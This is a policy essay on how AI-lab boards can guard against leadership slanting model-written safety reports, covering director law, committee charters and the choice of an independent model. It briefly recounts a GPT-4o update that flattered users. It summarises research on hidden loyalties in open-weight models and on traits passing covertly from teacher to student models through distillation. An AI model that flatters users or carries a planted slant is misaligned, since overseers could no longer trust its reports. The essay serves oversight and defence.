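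Expertise may protect directors less than one would hope. Xu and colleagues found that summaries stressing benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic. But in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), which collected 2,400 human judgements of true and false claims, framing affected whether people accepted false claims only among those familiar with the subject. These readers also accepted false claims in their original wording at above-chance rates, so framing does not fully explain their errors. The two studies measured different things and do not settle whether expertise protects readers. A former chief executive who knows business well but machine learning only slightly could be vulnerable in either way. Xu and colleagues also found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, and the directors of an AI lab probably trust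 it more than most people do.

Warning directors that a report may be biased has uncertain value. In the writing-assistant experiments, warnings before or after exposure did not reduce the influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found a benefit from short warnings, one version of which named the direction of the bias. Another experiment, with 2,144 Americans who talked to ChatGPT about economic policy, found that perceived political bias made a model less persuasive. The results may differ because people can more easily resist a model that argues with them than one that supplies their own sentences. A board that learned to discount every AI-written report would also discount the accurate ones, so a warning cannot replace checking the reports.

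A slant is also less likely to be noticed when a text has few readers. If one user in 100,000 noticed a fault in a public chatbot and complained, a million users would produce about ten complaints. A board report might have seven readers. If each had a 1 per cent chance of spotting a slant, the chance that at least one would do so is about 7 per cent. Sabour and colleagues found a higher rate in their financial scenarios, where 13.2 per cent of the people who used the plain manipulative assistant mentioned, unprompted, signs of an ulterior motive. At that rate, the chance for seven readers would be about 63 per cent.

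Both calculations assume that readers notice things independently, which directors do not, because they read the same page, hear the same presentation and trust the same chief executive. The 13.2 per cent also comes from conversations in which an assistant was pushing a bad choice, which is more conspicuous than leaving out a paragraph. Thousands of chatbot users can ask the same question and post the answers side by side, but directors can't. If a report had leaned the same way since its first edition, there would be no sudden change to notice.

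### Honest models, published rules and reluctant staff

Labs train their models to be honest, which makes it harder to slant a report. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with. It counts creating false impressions through selective framing as deception. A model that had learned this could refuse an instruction to hide incidents, or could mention the instruction in the report. Anthropic also asks Claude to treat as illegitimate any group inside the company that tries to bypass its official processes for training and overseeing the model. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, bars its models from pursuing goals beyond those that follow from legitimate instructions.

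Training of this kind should work best against a blatant order and much less well against an innocent-sounding instruction to be brief. It may also fail if someone changes the training, since the methods that make a model honest can also make it less honest. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users, but the company did not require models to pass a test for flattery before release.

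Leadership also writes the rules. The board may approve them, but company staff draft and interpret them and decide which models they cover. Anthropic says that its constitution applies to its general-access Claude models and that some models it trains for specialised uses do not fully fit it. An internal model that writes board papers could be one of these specialised models. The provision about official processes helps if a few people act without the company's knowledge, but it would not cover a chief executive who changed the rules through the proper channels.

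People outside a company usually cannot tell when it changes a model's settings. *Playing with the dials of belief* notes that outsiders have little insight into how the major providers choose their configurations or how often they change them. Publishing system prompts, as xAI promised to do, helps with public products, though readers still have to trust that the company is running the published version. It would not reveal the prompt of an internal reporting tool.

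Staff are the other obstacle. Retraining a model takes computing power and access that many employees could notice, and an engineer asked to make incident reports more cheerful might well refuse. Still, staff checks failed under ordinary conditions in the cases above. At xAI, one person got a change past the review process. At OpenAI, the release went ahead after testers said something felt wrong, with no sign that anyone meant harm.

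The committee can rely less on goodwill by asking leadership to confirm in writing which published rules cover the report-writing model. Leadership should bring any exception to the committee before it takes effect, along with test results showing whether the model follows the rule in practice.

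## What directors are entitled to see and allowed to rely on

Directors can ask leadership to confirm things in writing, but what happens if leadership refuses or answers vaguely depends on the directors' legal rights. Those rights come mainly from the law of the state where the company is incorporated. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Delaware courts have decided many of the leading American cases on what a board ought to know.

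### A director's right to company records

Section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to his or her position. Each director holds this right individually, so one can use it even if the rest of the board doesn't want the information. If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which can order an inspection without a full trial. The company must then prove that the director's purpose is improper, whereas a shareholder who wants the same records must prove that his or her purpose is proper.

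The courts have read the right broadly. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery called a director's access to information "essentially unfettered" and recognised three exceptions. Access can be limited if the director agreed to the limit in advance, if the board openly formed a committee without the director, or if the director has become the company's opponent in a dispute over which it is taking legal advice. The director knows about the limit in all three cases, but would not know that a report had been quietly slanted.

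In the *WeWork* litigation of 2020, managers had refused to give a board committee some of the company's legal communications, and the court held that management could not decide on its own to keep such material from directors. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley*, decided the same year, the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders go ahead with a claim that a chief executive negotiating a merger had not told his board about a proposal that could greatly increase his pay. A chief executive who hides something important from directors can therefore be sued, but only if someone discovers the concealment.

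The main weakness of section 220(d) as a protection against slanted reports is that directors must know what to ask for. The OpenAI directors who learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media presumably had a right to the company's records, but they would have needed to know about the launch to ask for records of it. The right also covers only records that exist, so a court cannot order a company to produce an old version of a system prompt that nobody kept.

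A company might also dispute what counts as a record. In 2025 Delaware cut back what shareholders can demand under section 220, partly by defining "books and records" as a list of formal documents such as minutes and board materials. The list does not include monitoring thresholds or rejected drafts. The definition appears to apply to the whole section, so a company could argue that it limits directors too. A director could respond that nobody can oversee a company from its minutes alone. That argument might well succeed, but a court probably would not rule on it before the next board meeting.

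### Relying on a report that a model wrote

Section 141(e) of the same law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. This also applies when they rely on outside experts, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence.

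The Delaware Supreme Court said in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance." The directors in that case had approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive, who had not studied the price properly himself. The court held that the directors had not informed themselves adequately.

An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' commentary, points out that Delaware's statute assumes the officers, employees and experts directors rely on are people who can exercise professional judgement and take legal responsibility, which an AI model cannot do. The article concludes that directors should rely on the people who use and check a model, not directly on its output. On this view, reliance is more likely to be reasonable when qualified staff have reviewed the output and remain accountable for what they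 tell the board.

A company could try to avoid the problem by treating the output as a record, since section 141(e) also protects reliance on the company's records and does not require a person to have made them. The argument seems fairly strong for an automatic log of events. It is much weaker for an analysis in which a model concludes that 35 of 40 incidents were harmless, because that is an opinion, and the statute's protection for relying on opinions depends on who gave them.

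In the hypothetical quarter described earlier, a stricter threshold cut the reported incidents from 320 to 180. If the head of monitoring reports 180 incidents and the directors don't know the threshold changed, section 141(e) probably protects them. Their position is worse if they have read an inventory page showing 320 incidents at the old threshold and ask no questions. Directors who investigate how their reports are made thus lose some legal protection, which might tempt a cautious director not to look. But a court is unlikely to regard deliberate ignorance as good faith.

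The protection also doesn't ensure that the information is true. Under the approach in the Mondaq article, an employee's signature on a model-written report may be enough to protect a director from liability even if the report completely misled them. A signature from someone who had ten minutes to read 60 pages gives the board very little assurance. The signer should state which claims they checked against the underlying records, and how.

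### Australia and England

Australian law reaches a similar result under a stricter test. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, explains it in a published lecture, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell 2026). Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act presumes that a director's reliance was reasonable if the information came from a suitable employee, adviser, fellow director or committee, and the director made an "independent assessment" of it. Delaware's section 141(e) does not include the second condition. Bell doubts that section 189 guarantees protection to a director who relies on a model's output, even if an employee passes it on. He asks how anyone can independently assess advice when its reasoning and source data may be unknowable.

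Australian law lets directors delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", which does not include a model. Directors are responsible for what the delegate does unless they believed, on reasonable grounds and after any inquiry the circumstances called for, that the delegate was reliable and competent. Bell asks how this rule applies when an employee hands a delegated task to a model. The law might require the employee to be competent at the task, at using AI, or at both. It might also treat the arrangement as a delegation to the model, which the statute does not allow.

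In *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 Australian judgment about the former directors and officers of the casino company Star Entertainment, Justice Michael Lee said boards should formally adopt policies on AI use. According to *The unread board pack* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Maddocks, this covers management's use of AI to prepare board papers as well as directors' own use. Lee also said that AI summaries do not replace careful reading, and that management should supply papers directors can digest without them. These were general remarks, and Maddocks notes that there are no specific legal rules on the subject yet.

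Bell comes closest to a practical rule. He suggests that boards adopt policies requiring management to tell them whether it used AI in preparing reports, advice or recommendations, how it obtained and verified the output, and whether it considers the result reliable. This is close to the disclosure line that a committee could ask for in every paper, but it also usefully makes management commit itself on reliability. Such a policy would catch careless use of a model, but someone who had deliberately altered the model could easily make the same disclosures.

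English law relies more on general duties. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement, and the Act contains no list of protected sources like Delaware's. In *Re Barings (No 5)*, which followed the collapse of Barings Bank, the High Court held that directors may delegate and may trust their staff to a reasonable extent but must still supervise them. According to a later decision, *Madoff Securities v Raven*, directors breach their duty if they let a dominant colleague bamboozle or manipulate them into giving up oversight altogether. Bell thinks that a confident AI system could have the same effect.

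In an article by Board Intelligence, which sells AI tools to boards, Andrew Likierman of London Business School worries that directors who all read the same AI summary may arrive at the meeting with the same first impression. He also says a court would want to know what information a director had, how it was framed and what questions the director asked. It would therefore help English directors if the minutes recorded their questions about how a model-written report was made.

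### The duty to keep a reporting system

Directors also have to make sure that information reaches them. This duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case, and the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) joins the two failures with "and", but under *Stone* either one is enough.

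Directors are rarely held liable because shareholders must show bad faith. Delaware companies can shield their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most do, but they cannot do so for disloyalty, which includes consciously failing to oversee the company. Akin Gump adds that no regulation sets a baseline for AI comparable to the rules on audit committees, so directors cannot point to a completed checklist.

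In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders proceed with a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak in which three people died. The shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring management to report on food safety, and that management had seen worrying test results that never appeared in the board's minutes. The court reasoned that food safety was central to a company that made only food. A case against Boeing's directors survived on similar grounds in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 Max. Shareholders alleged that the board heard about safety when management chose to raise it, usually in connection with production and revenue.

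The safety of an AI lab's models is plausibly as central to its business as safe ice cream was to Blue Bell's. A lab's board should therefore have a committee, a fixed schedule and reports that management must send whether or not the news is good. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers too must watch for serious problems within their own areas and report them upwards.

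The *Caremark* duty gives directors a strong reason to demand regular reports but only a weak reason to test them, at least until something looks wrong. A board that received a slanted incident report every quarter would have a reporting system, and it could not consciously ignore a fault it did not know about.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

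1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

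The fourth layer is the most useful to a director because a committee member at any of the six companies can point out that an executive publicly agreed to send such reports. But the Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Business Standard notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. According to the Accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

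As reported, the Accord also leaves open who writes the reports, whether a model may write them, and whether the committee can see the records behind them. Three separate reports are a weaker safeguard if the teams all draw on one monitoring model. In the hypothetical quarter, the control team, the internal checkers and the outside auditor could each honestly report 180 incidents if they all started from the sessions that the monitor had flagged. An auditor who sampled the unflagged sessions would find incidents that the monitor missed. A committee should therefore ask each group where its data came from before relying on their agreement.

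### Who can compel disclosure at the main labs

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has firmer legal backing than most board committees. Under an October 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports.

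The committee needs accurate information to know when to use its power to halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the commercial company's. The memorandum lets him observe the commercial board's meetings and see the information on AI safety that it receives, so if management's reports were slanted, he would see the same slanted reports. Because he is not a director of the commercial company, he probably cannot inspect its records himself under section 220(d). Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is also only an observer on the commercial board.

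Many other foundation directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit-law scholar, worries that this exposes them to the temptation of profit. It also gives them a director's right to the company's records, which makes them better placed to investigate even though they are less independent. Committee members who are directors of the commercial company could obtain the records, and Kolter could help judge them.

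Anthropic divides control differently. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its shares began trading on 19 November, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. Its trustees are meant to be independent and have no financial stake in the company. A separate company owned by the seven co-founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

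The trust may have less control of the board than the usual summary suggests, which gives it four of the seven seats and the founders three. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-written digest of an Associated Press story, says the trust chooses three directors outright. It nominates a fourth, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent members, but Anthropic is exempt because of the trust's power over the board. A director should check the prospectus for the terms of the fourth seat, because that seat could decide a vote on whether to investigate the chief executive.

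NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They can act only through the directors they elect. They also largely depend on those directors for information, because a trustee is not a director and so has no right of inspection under section 220(d). The directors they elect have that right, as do Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who were the two members of the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

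All seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can also dissolve the trust, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, which retells an NPR story. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over safety. Such a fight would at least be public, but trustees who received reassuring reports would have no reason to start one.

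Directors have less support where one founder controls the vote. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can vote out any director, including the members of the independent committee that he agreed to when he signed the Accord. A sitting director at Meta, a Delaware company, still has the full right to inspect records, but Zuckerberg could remove a director who used it against his wishes. Elon Musk's position at xAI is similar, but under different law. SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so a director there would start from the Texas statute.

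None of these arrangements clearly lets an outsider demand the system prompt or the monitoring threshold behind a board report. California's attorney general, who supervises charities, may come closest to having that power at OpenAI. At other labs, an individual director who is willing to ask is best placed to get this information.

### What the committee's charter should contain

A Delaware board committee has the powers that the board's resolution or the company's by-laws give it. Its charter can therefore grant in advance access to information that an individual director might otherwise have to sue for. Federal law sets a precedent for generous terms by requiring listed companies to let their audit committees hire their own advisers at the company's expense. A safety committee has no such right unless the board grants it.

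| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Raw records | Any member may inspect and copy the records behind any statement in a board paper, including monitoring logs, thresholds, prompts and rejected drafts, within five working days |
| Notice of model changes | Management tells the committee before anyone changes the weights, system prompt, flagging threshold or data feed (the stream of company records supplied to the tool) of a model behind a board report; in an emergency, within 24 hours afterwards |
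| Use of AI | Every paper states what a model contributed, how staff checked it and whether management considers it reliable |
| Named author | An employee signs each paper and lists the claims that he or she compared with the records |
| Budget and advisers | The committee sets its own budget and hires and dismisses its own lawyers, assessors and technical staff |
| Access to staff | Members may speak to any employee without a manager present |
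| Refusals | Management gives any refusal or redaction in writing, and the minutes record it |
| Amendment | The board may narrow these powers only with the consent of a majority of the committee |

The clause on raw records avoids the argument about what section 220 covers by naming the things a company might otherwise claim are not records. The clause on named authors is meant to preserve directors' protection under section 141(e), and the clause on AI use follows Bell's suggestion.

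The requirement to give notice of model changes will meet the most resistance, and some of it is justified. Labs adjust prompts and thresholds constantly, and a committee that received 200 notices a quarter would stop reading them. Limiting the clause to models used to produce board reports should greatly reduce the number. For routine changes, management could instead send a monthly list that includes the results of running the same records through the old and new versions. The committee could then ignore changes that made no difference to the figures.

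Management may also object that raw access would expose trade secrets to part-time directors with outside interests. The concern is legitimate. For example, Shivon Zilis sat on OpenAI's board while working for Musk, who later founded a competitor. The charter could address it with rules on how members handle records and a duty to step aside when they have a conflict of interest, as long as the committee, not the chief executive, decides who has one. Sending records to an outside assessor raises separate questions of confidentiality and legal privilege.

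The budget need not be large. In the hypothetical quarter, an assessor could reread every flagged session in 120 hours, or about three working weeks, which is as long as staff took. Reading a sample of 400 sessions that the monitor did not flag would take another 100 hours. The committee does need to be able to order this work without asking the finance department, which reports to the chief executive.

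The amendment clause is currently the weakest, because a board that adopts a charter by resolution can usually repeal it the same way. Putting the powers in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, would make them harder to remove, because changing it requires both a board vote and a shareholder vote. That would help at a company with dispersed shareholders, but Meta's founder could outvote everyone else, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Lasting protection at these companies would depend on a class of shares that the founders do not control.

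## Giving the board a model the chief executive cannot change

A charter can give a committee the right to see the records behind a board paper, but someone has to read them. The hypothetical lab in the earlier examples runs 200,000 agent sessions a quarter, so its directors will need a model to do most of the reading. If leadership supplies and maintains that model, the directors will only get a second summary from the source that produced the board paper. The committee has to decide whose model to use, who may change it and who can see the directors' questions.

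### What directors use now

Many directors already use AI for board work, mostly without rules. The trade publication Corporate Board Member and the Diligent Institute, which belongs to a seller of board software, surveyed 104 directors of American public companies. According to Nolen's *Board AI use rises* (2026), the survey found that 82 per cent had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66 per cent in September 2025, and only 6 per cent reported a formal policy for the board. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* adds that about 30 per cent had used it to summarise board papers and 49 per cent had heard of colleagues using consumer tools. A law firm's note, Thompson Coburn's *Directors' Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026), quotes the same 82 per cent without naming the survey, so a reader could mistake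 it for independent confirmation.

OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), a separate survey of 531 governance professionals, reports that 92 per cent of directors use AI. OnBoard also sells board software, and both sellers gain if boards believe their rules have not kept up with AI use. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey run with the Society for Corporate Governance, mostly questioned corporate secretaries and company lawyers. Of the 73 at public companies who answered the question, 71 per cent did not know whether directors had used AI for meeting-related work. The surveys are compatible if many directors use AI without telling the company.

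Directors who use AI tools privately keep their questions away from leadership. But each director picks a tool and its settings alone, and confidential papers may end up in a consumer account. The tool may not be independent either. OnBoard names ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot as the default choices, and Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. An OpenAI director who used either one to check a management summary could be relying on leadership's own model.

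### Four models to choose from

| Choice | Who can change it | Capability | Cost | Slant it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's current model, through the committee's account | Leadership controls the weights, updates and service; the committee writes a system prompt, but the company could add its own instructions | The best available to the committee | Little or nothing extra | Anything leadership trains in or adds, at any time |
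| A snapshot (a fixed copy of the lab's model) kept by a third party | Nobody, if the custodian is honest; the committee writes the prompt and decides when to replace the copy | The lab's best at first, then falling behind | Probably the highest: secure storage, large machines and staff | Anything leadership had trained in by the copying date |
| A competitor's model | The rival controls the weights, updates and service; the committee holds the account and writes the prompt | Close to the lab's own | Usage fees | The rival's interests, and any the labs share |
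| An open-weight model | The maker fixed the weights at release; the committee controls its copy, prompt and updates | Several months behind | Usage fees or rented machines | The maker's interests, and traits from models it learned from |

Even if the committee has its own account with the lab, staff could send its requests to a different model, because the company can identify the account behind each request. The committee's law firm could make this harder by opening an ordinary customer account in its own name. Leadership would not know which customer to target, and a change for every customer would face the kind of public scrutiny that exposed Grok's altered prompt. A hidden objective that affected only board papers could still go unnoticed.

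A snapshot of the model is protected from later tampering, but any tampering done before it was taken remains in it. The main advantage is that the committee could run each quarter's records through the same model and know that a change in the count did not come from a change in the model. But the weights are among a lab's most valuable secrets, and leadership could reasonably worry about theft from a second location.

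The lab's leadership cannot change a competitor's model, but using one would mean sending sensitive records to a rival. The rival might also gain from summaries that exaggerated the lab's problems, although tuning its model against one customer would put its reputation at risk. A more likely problem is a bias that the labs share. For example, they might all prefer that a certain type of incident not count as serious enough to report to regulators.

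With an open-weight model, neither leadership nor the maker can change the committee's copy after download, and the maker had no reason to design it around one company's board papers. Kwon and colleagues found that people can already hide simple loyalties in such models, which is a reason to test one before relying on it. Directors also need to check who made it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI lists as open-weight, would be a poor choice for OpenAI's board. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. These models might be biased on political questions or in comparisons with American rivals, but it is harder to see why they would miscount incidents.

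### How far open-weight models lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, has no newer general figure, but it lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. The cyber gap matters because the incidents a board most needs to understand may be break-ins by the lab's own agents.

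The general figure may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applied to Epoch's average, that would mean a gap of seven or eight months, though this is a rough guess because the index may already include some private tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to describing the gap as a single distance because this hides which abilities the open models lack. A committee should therefore test a candidate model on a sample of the lab's own incident records, which will be more informative than a general index.

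A snapshot would fall roughly eight points behind the frontier in under nine months, which is about as far behind as the typical leading open-weight model was. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on the index, in August 2025 and GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2, in April 2026. Unless the custodian replaced the snapshot at least twice a year, the committee would be accepting the security risk for little gain in capability over an open-weight model.

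Suppose an average session contains 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and a provider charges $10 per million tokens (both figures are made up). Having a model read the 480 flagged sessions from the earlier example, plus a sample of 400 that the monitor did not flag, would cost $440 in fees. Reading all 200,000 sessions would cost $100,000. A committee with a modest budget could afford the smaller review every quarter and perhaps the full one once a year. Staff to set up the model and check its output would probably cost more than the fees.

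### Why a model with a shared origin may not be independent

The lab might offer the committee a separate, smaller model that it had trained on the outputs of its main model. This process is called distillation, and the main model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. Experiments since 2025 give directors some reason to doubt that the student would make different mistakes from its teacher.

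*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues. The experimenters told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a student model, a copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student often said cats when asked for its favourite animal, though the word never appeared in its fine-tuning data. The preference seemed to transfer only when the two models shared a base model.

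Later work found that a shared base matters a great deal but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small student models on numbers generated by a teacher model, then counted the runs in which the student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than in every control run. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97 per cent of runs met this test, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When they came from two different model families, 14 per cent met it, and the median rise among those runs was 2.5 points.

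Other experiments also found little or no transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), the teacher came from Alibaba's Qwen family. A Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while a student built on Meta's Llama did so in only a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and another family, OLMo.

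Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they retrained all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that needs less computing power and trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues saw transfer with full retraining, but in a model with only 160 million parameters, far smaller than any a board would use. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 0.9 per cent with another. A committee's own prompt might therefore switch off an inherited trait, or hide it during a test.

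A love of cats is very different from a habit of playing down incidents. *Imprinting* (2026) is a closer match, because its students learned from ordinary answers to tasks, as a lab's smaller models do. They picked up both skills and dispositions from teachers that were either more or less accepting of harm. The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2 per cent of positions in the text, yet leaving those positions out of training removed a substantial part of the effect. Someone reading the training answers would have been unlikely to notice the difference.

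This evidence justifies asking which base model a candidate was built on and which other models' outputs it was trained on, though it doesn't prove that a slant towards a chief executive would survive distillation. The answer may be incomplete for open-weight models, because some makers may train on the outputs of leading closed models without saying so. Even then, the evidence suggests that a trait would usually weaken when passed to a model from a different family.

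On balance, an open-weight model from an unconnected maker is the best default. It is the only one of the four options that lets the committee control the weights, the prompt and the updates, and being several months behind in capability should matter little for sorting and summarising records. For the hardest cases, such as a complicated cyberattack, the committee could also use a more capable model and have a person read any session on which the two models' results differ.

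### Rules for running the committee's model

The committee should decide what the model has to look for, and a technical adviser it hires should turn that into a system prompt. Two members should approve the wording before anyone uses it, and neither the chief executive's office nor the team under review should edit it. Directors can also slant a report, since a prompt that asked for evidence of concealment would probably produce some. It would be better to tell the model to list every event that meets a written definition, quote the record for each, and mark the uncertain ones. Management should receive the definition because it may spot a mistake in it.

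An open-weight model stays the same until the committee replaces it. A commercial provider may update or retire a version on its own schedule, so the contract should name the version and require notice of its retirement. In either case, the committee should approve a new version only after the adviser has run one quarter's records through both versions and explained any difference in the results. The adviser could install urgent security fixes to the surrounding software without waiting for a meeting, and report them afterwards.

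Directors' questions to the model should stay private. Executives who saw them could work out which incident worries the committee, then prepare an explanation or alter the relevant records. At an AI lab, the company's monitoring model may read activity on company laptops, so committee members should use devices and logins that company staff do not administer. The invoice for the model should show a total, not itemised use.

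Giving a board committee its own platform conflicts with the usual legal advice. Goodwin and Thompson Coburn both favour platforms that the company controls, and Thompson Coburn warns that outside tools can endanger confidentiality and legal privilege. The firms are concerned about leaks, which a committee can guard against without giving leadership control of its account. The board can pass a resolution approving the committee's platform, so that members do not break company policy by using it, and the committee's own lawyers can negotiate the terms. Thompson Coburn also advises extra safeguards for material from executive sessions, which directors hold without management, and this is a good precedent for the committee.

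A chief executive who sits on the board has a director's right to company records, which might include the committee's questions to the model. The resolution should therefore use the exception in *Kalisman v. Friedman* for openly formed committees, by stating that the committee excludes the chief executive and owns its prompts and the model's answers. The chief executive should know that the model exists and broadly what it reads, but not what members ask it. A court may still order the committee to produce its questions in a lawsuit, so members should write them with that in mind.

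### Whether the chief executive would share less

People who favour giving directors AI usually argue that it will improve directors' access to information. Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, a paper from Stanford's corporate governance programme, argue that AI will narrow the gap between what managers know and what directors know, because directors will be able to search and combine public and company information themselves. They expect directors to spend more time preparing for meetings. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, add that AI could search years of past board papers for inconsistencies.

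Larcker and colleagues also list complications. Executives can rehearse a presentation with an AI that looks for weak points in it. Companies will have to decide which data to keep from directors, models make errors, and a large number of automatic warnings could create a record that increases directors' liability. The paper does not discuss a tool that leadership has altered. Its argument depends on directors' AI searching real records, so it matters who controls the model.

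Older research suggests that stronger oversight can make a board less informed. Adams and Ferreira argued in 2007 that a board's job of advising the chief executive conflicts with its job of monitoring him or her. A board can give good advice only if the chief executive explains the problem, but the explanation may show the board that he or she is not up to the job. Closer monitoring makes it riskier for the chief executive to be frank, so shareholders may do better with a somewhat friendly board.

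Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, a working paper revised in August 2026, add AI to this conflict. In their mathematical model, a chief executive finds a business deal and tries to assess it. Without help, the assessment is right half the time, and the chief executive can check whether it is. If it is wrong, the chief executive can ask the board, which gives the right answer with probability 1 − η, where η is the loss from drawing directors away from their other work. A correct assessment earns a bonus, w. But asking for help reveals the failure, and with probability π the board is tough enough to dismiss the chief executive, who then loses the personal benefit, B, of keeping the job.

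The chief executive asks for help only if the expected bonus is worth at least as much as the risk to the job:

(1 − η)w ≥ πB

AI changes this in two ways. It can solve some problems alone, which Ferreira and Li call its problem-solving capability. If it solves a share κ of the problems that defeat the chief executive, he or she can consult it privately and still have a chance at the bonus. The condition becomes (1 − η − κ)w ≥ πB, so the chief executive will keep talking to the board only if π falls. AI can also make the chief executive better at assessing deals, which is its skill-augmenting capability. Shareholders can then motivate the same effort with a smaller bonus, but that gives the chief executive less reason to admit a failure, so π again has to fall.

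The values that the paper uses in its charts show the size of the effect. They are illustrations, not estimates from real companies.

| Case | Bonus, as a share of a good deal's value | Chance that the board is tough (π) | Chance of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.0% | 50% | 25% |
| AI solves 20% of the problems that defeat the chief executive | 3.3% | 28% | 14% |
| AI also multiplies the chief executive's skill by 1.5 | 2.7% | 23% | 8% |
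| The board's own AI also raises its success rate from 60% to 80% | 2.7% | 34% | 11% |

Ferreira and Li supply the formulas and values behind the first three rows, and the 80 per cent in the last row is an added assumption. Problem-solving AI lowers the company's value because it keeps weak chief executives in their jobs. Skill-augmenting AI raises the company's value despite weaker monitoring. Chief executives are no better off in either case, because lower pay offsets their greater job security.

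Judging by the last row, AI that makes directors better advisers only partly offsets the chief executive's AI. Ferreira and Li show that monitoring rises above its earlier level only if progress in AI favours the board strongly enough, and that it weakens if AI improves equally for both sides.

The paper also covers AI that lets a board discover some of the chief executive's problems without being told, which is closer to a committee reading company records. This doesn't change what the chief executive chooses to share, because shareholders have already set pay and monitoring so that disclosure is at least as attractive as silence. If the board discovers a problem the chief executive kept quiet about, the outcome for the chief executive is the same as if they had disclosed it, so the possibility of discovery doesn't make silence any more or less attractive relative to disclosure.

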